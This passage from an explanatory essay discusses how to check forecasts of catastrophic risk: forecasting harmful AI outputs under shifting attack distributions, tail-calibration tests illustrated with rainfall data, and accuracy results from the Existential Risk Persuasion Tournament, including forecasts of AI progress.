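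The training can also help when the test and deployment distributions differ. When the tests included only the mildest kind of attack, training on examples of stronger kinds still reduced the squared error by a factor of about 59. But this requires samples of the attacks that will occur, which nobody has for attacks that haven't been invented. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or small trial releases, then updating the forecast during deployment. This helps with gradual changes, but a sudden change could cause harm before anyone updates the forecast.

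Even an accurate forecast of harmful outputs covers only the first step towards a catastrophe. Sampling the model gives no estimate of what attackers would do next or whether other safeguards would stop them.

### Forecasts of severity

Smaller disasters are real events, so they also provide evidence about the later steps. For example, a forecaster can give a probability distribution for the number of deaths in each outbreak, and an analyst can check whether its upper tail is right. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, by Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), sets out two conditions for outcomes above a high threshold t.

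The occurrence condition is that outcomes exceed t as often as the forecasts imply. The analyst computes

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t)/(sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t),

which should approach 1 as the threshold rises. The severity condition concerns how far above t the outcomes fall. If F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than y, the position of an outcome within the forecast's upper tail is

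z = [F(y) − F(t)]/[1 − F(t)].

As the threshold t rises, these positions should become evenly spread between 0 and 1. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to more than 1,000 deaths and a 1% probability to more than 10,000. With t at 1,000 deaths, an outbreak that kills 10,000 people has a position of (0.99 − 0.90)/0.10, or 0.9. If far more than a tenth of the outbreaks above the threshold have positions above 0.9, the forecasts understate how bad large outbreaks get.

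Both conditions are necessary. A forecaster who understates the probability of every death toll above 1,000 by a factor of ten gets the severity positions right, because the errors cancel in the formula for z, but has an occurrence ratio of 10. A forecaster who is right on average about how often outcomes exceed the threshold, but expects the worst outcomes in the wrong places, passes the occurrence check and fails the severity check.

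Proper scores can't replace these checks. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that, under any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. They show that combining several scores doesn't solve the problem.

For example, they corrected 81,548 daily rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations with two statistical models, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which suits extremes better. The logistic forecasts were about 1% more accurate on the continuous ranked probability score, but they understated the risk of very heavy rain. Tests of both conditions rejected the logistic forecasts at thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres, with p-values near zero.

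The extreme value forecasts did much better, but the test results were mixed. At 10 millimetres the p-values were 0.13 for occurrence and 0.01 for severity, and at 15 millimetres they were 0.04 and 0.83. Only about 0.5% of days had more than 15 millimetres of rain, which leaves roughly 400 outcomes. The better severity result at 15 millimetres might mean that the forecasts were more accurate at the extreme, or only that the test had less data. The tests also assumed independent outcomes, although one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations.

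Catastrophes would leave far fewer outcomes to check forecasts against than smaller events would. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 outbreaks kill more than 1,000 people, and outbreaks become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. About ten outbreaks would exceed 10,000 deaths, about one would exceed 100,000, and the expected number above a million would be 0.1. An analyst could check the forecasts fairly well at 1,000 deaths but hardly at all at a million. Allen and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as a compromise between reaching the true tail and keeping enough data. There is not yet a single formal test of tail calibration.

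Extreme value theory offers a partial answer. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. If the threshold is high enough, an analyst can therefore use moderately extreme outcomes to estimate how quickly the probability falls as outcomes become more extreme.

Smaller events may be a poor guide to the worst ones, which may have a different cause. Even if the probability of natural outbreaks declined steadily as death tolls rose to 100,000, that wouldn't reveal the risk from a pathogen designed to spread. A test set that omits a rare kind of query has the same problem. Allen and colleagues' method allows separate checks for different groups of forecasts, so natural and deliberate outbreaks could be checked separately. But each group would contain fewer extreme events, and there would be no outcomes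 to check for a cause that has never operated.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Another option is to judge the forecasters by their answers to other questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% probability to human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%.

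If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Any record of extinction forecasts that people can examine therefore contains only non-events, and a forecaster who says 0% will always have the best score. Evidence about who is right must come from something other than these scores.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants and the least accurate were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

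Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

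The two groups did differ on AI. Both underestimated its progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
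| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the experts a joint probability about 65 times as high as the superforecasters', but this assumes the four outcomes were independent. Faster progress in language models contributed to all of them, so the evidence is weaker than the factor of 65 suggests. It also concerns how fast AI improves, and someone can be right about that and wrong about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

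The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their forecasts of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so their accuracy doesn't help to settle the disagreement. This doesn't rule out that short-run skill is useful for long-run questions, because with only 38 questions, luck affects each person's accuracy score and pushes any correlation towards zero. Even a strong correlation would show only what accurate forecasters believe, and they could still be wrong about extinction.

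The main objection to this approach is that forecasting short-run events and forecasting extinction may require different skills. People could do well on many of the short-run questions by extending a trend or expecting little to change. Forecasting extinction means judging an event with no precedent, often by reasoning through a chain of causes that no trend describes. Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark check on panels of language models has the same limitation.

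The questions that resolve in 2030 will partly test whether forecasting skill carries over to longer periods. The institute plans to examine whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risk. It could also check whether those who were accurate by 2025 are still accurate in 2030. If they are, that would be some evidence that their skill lasts, although 2100 is much further away.

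Some of these questions could distinguish the groups more clearly. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% probability and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the outcome will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, whereas if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by a factor of only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09.
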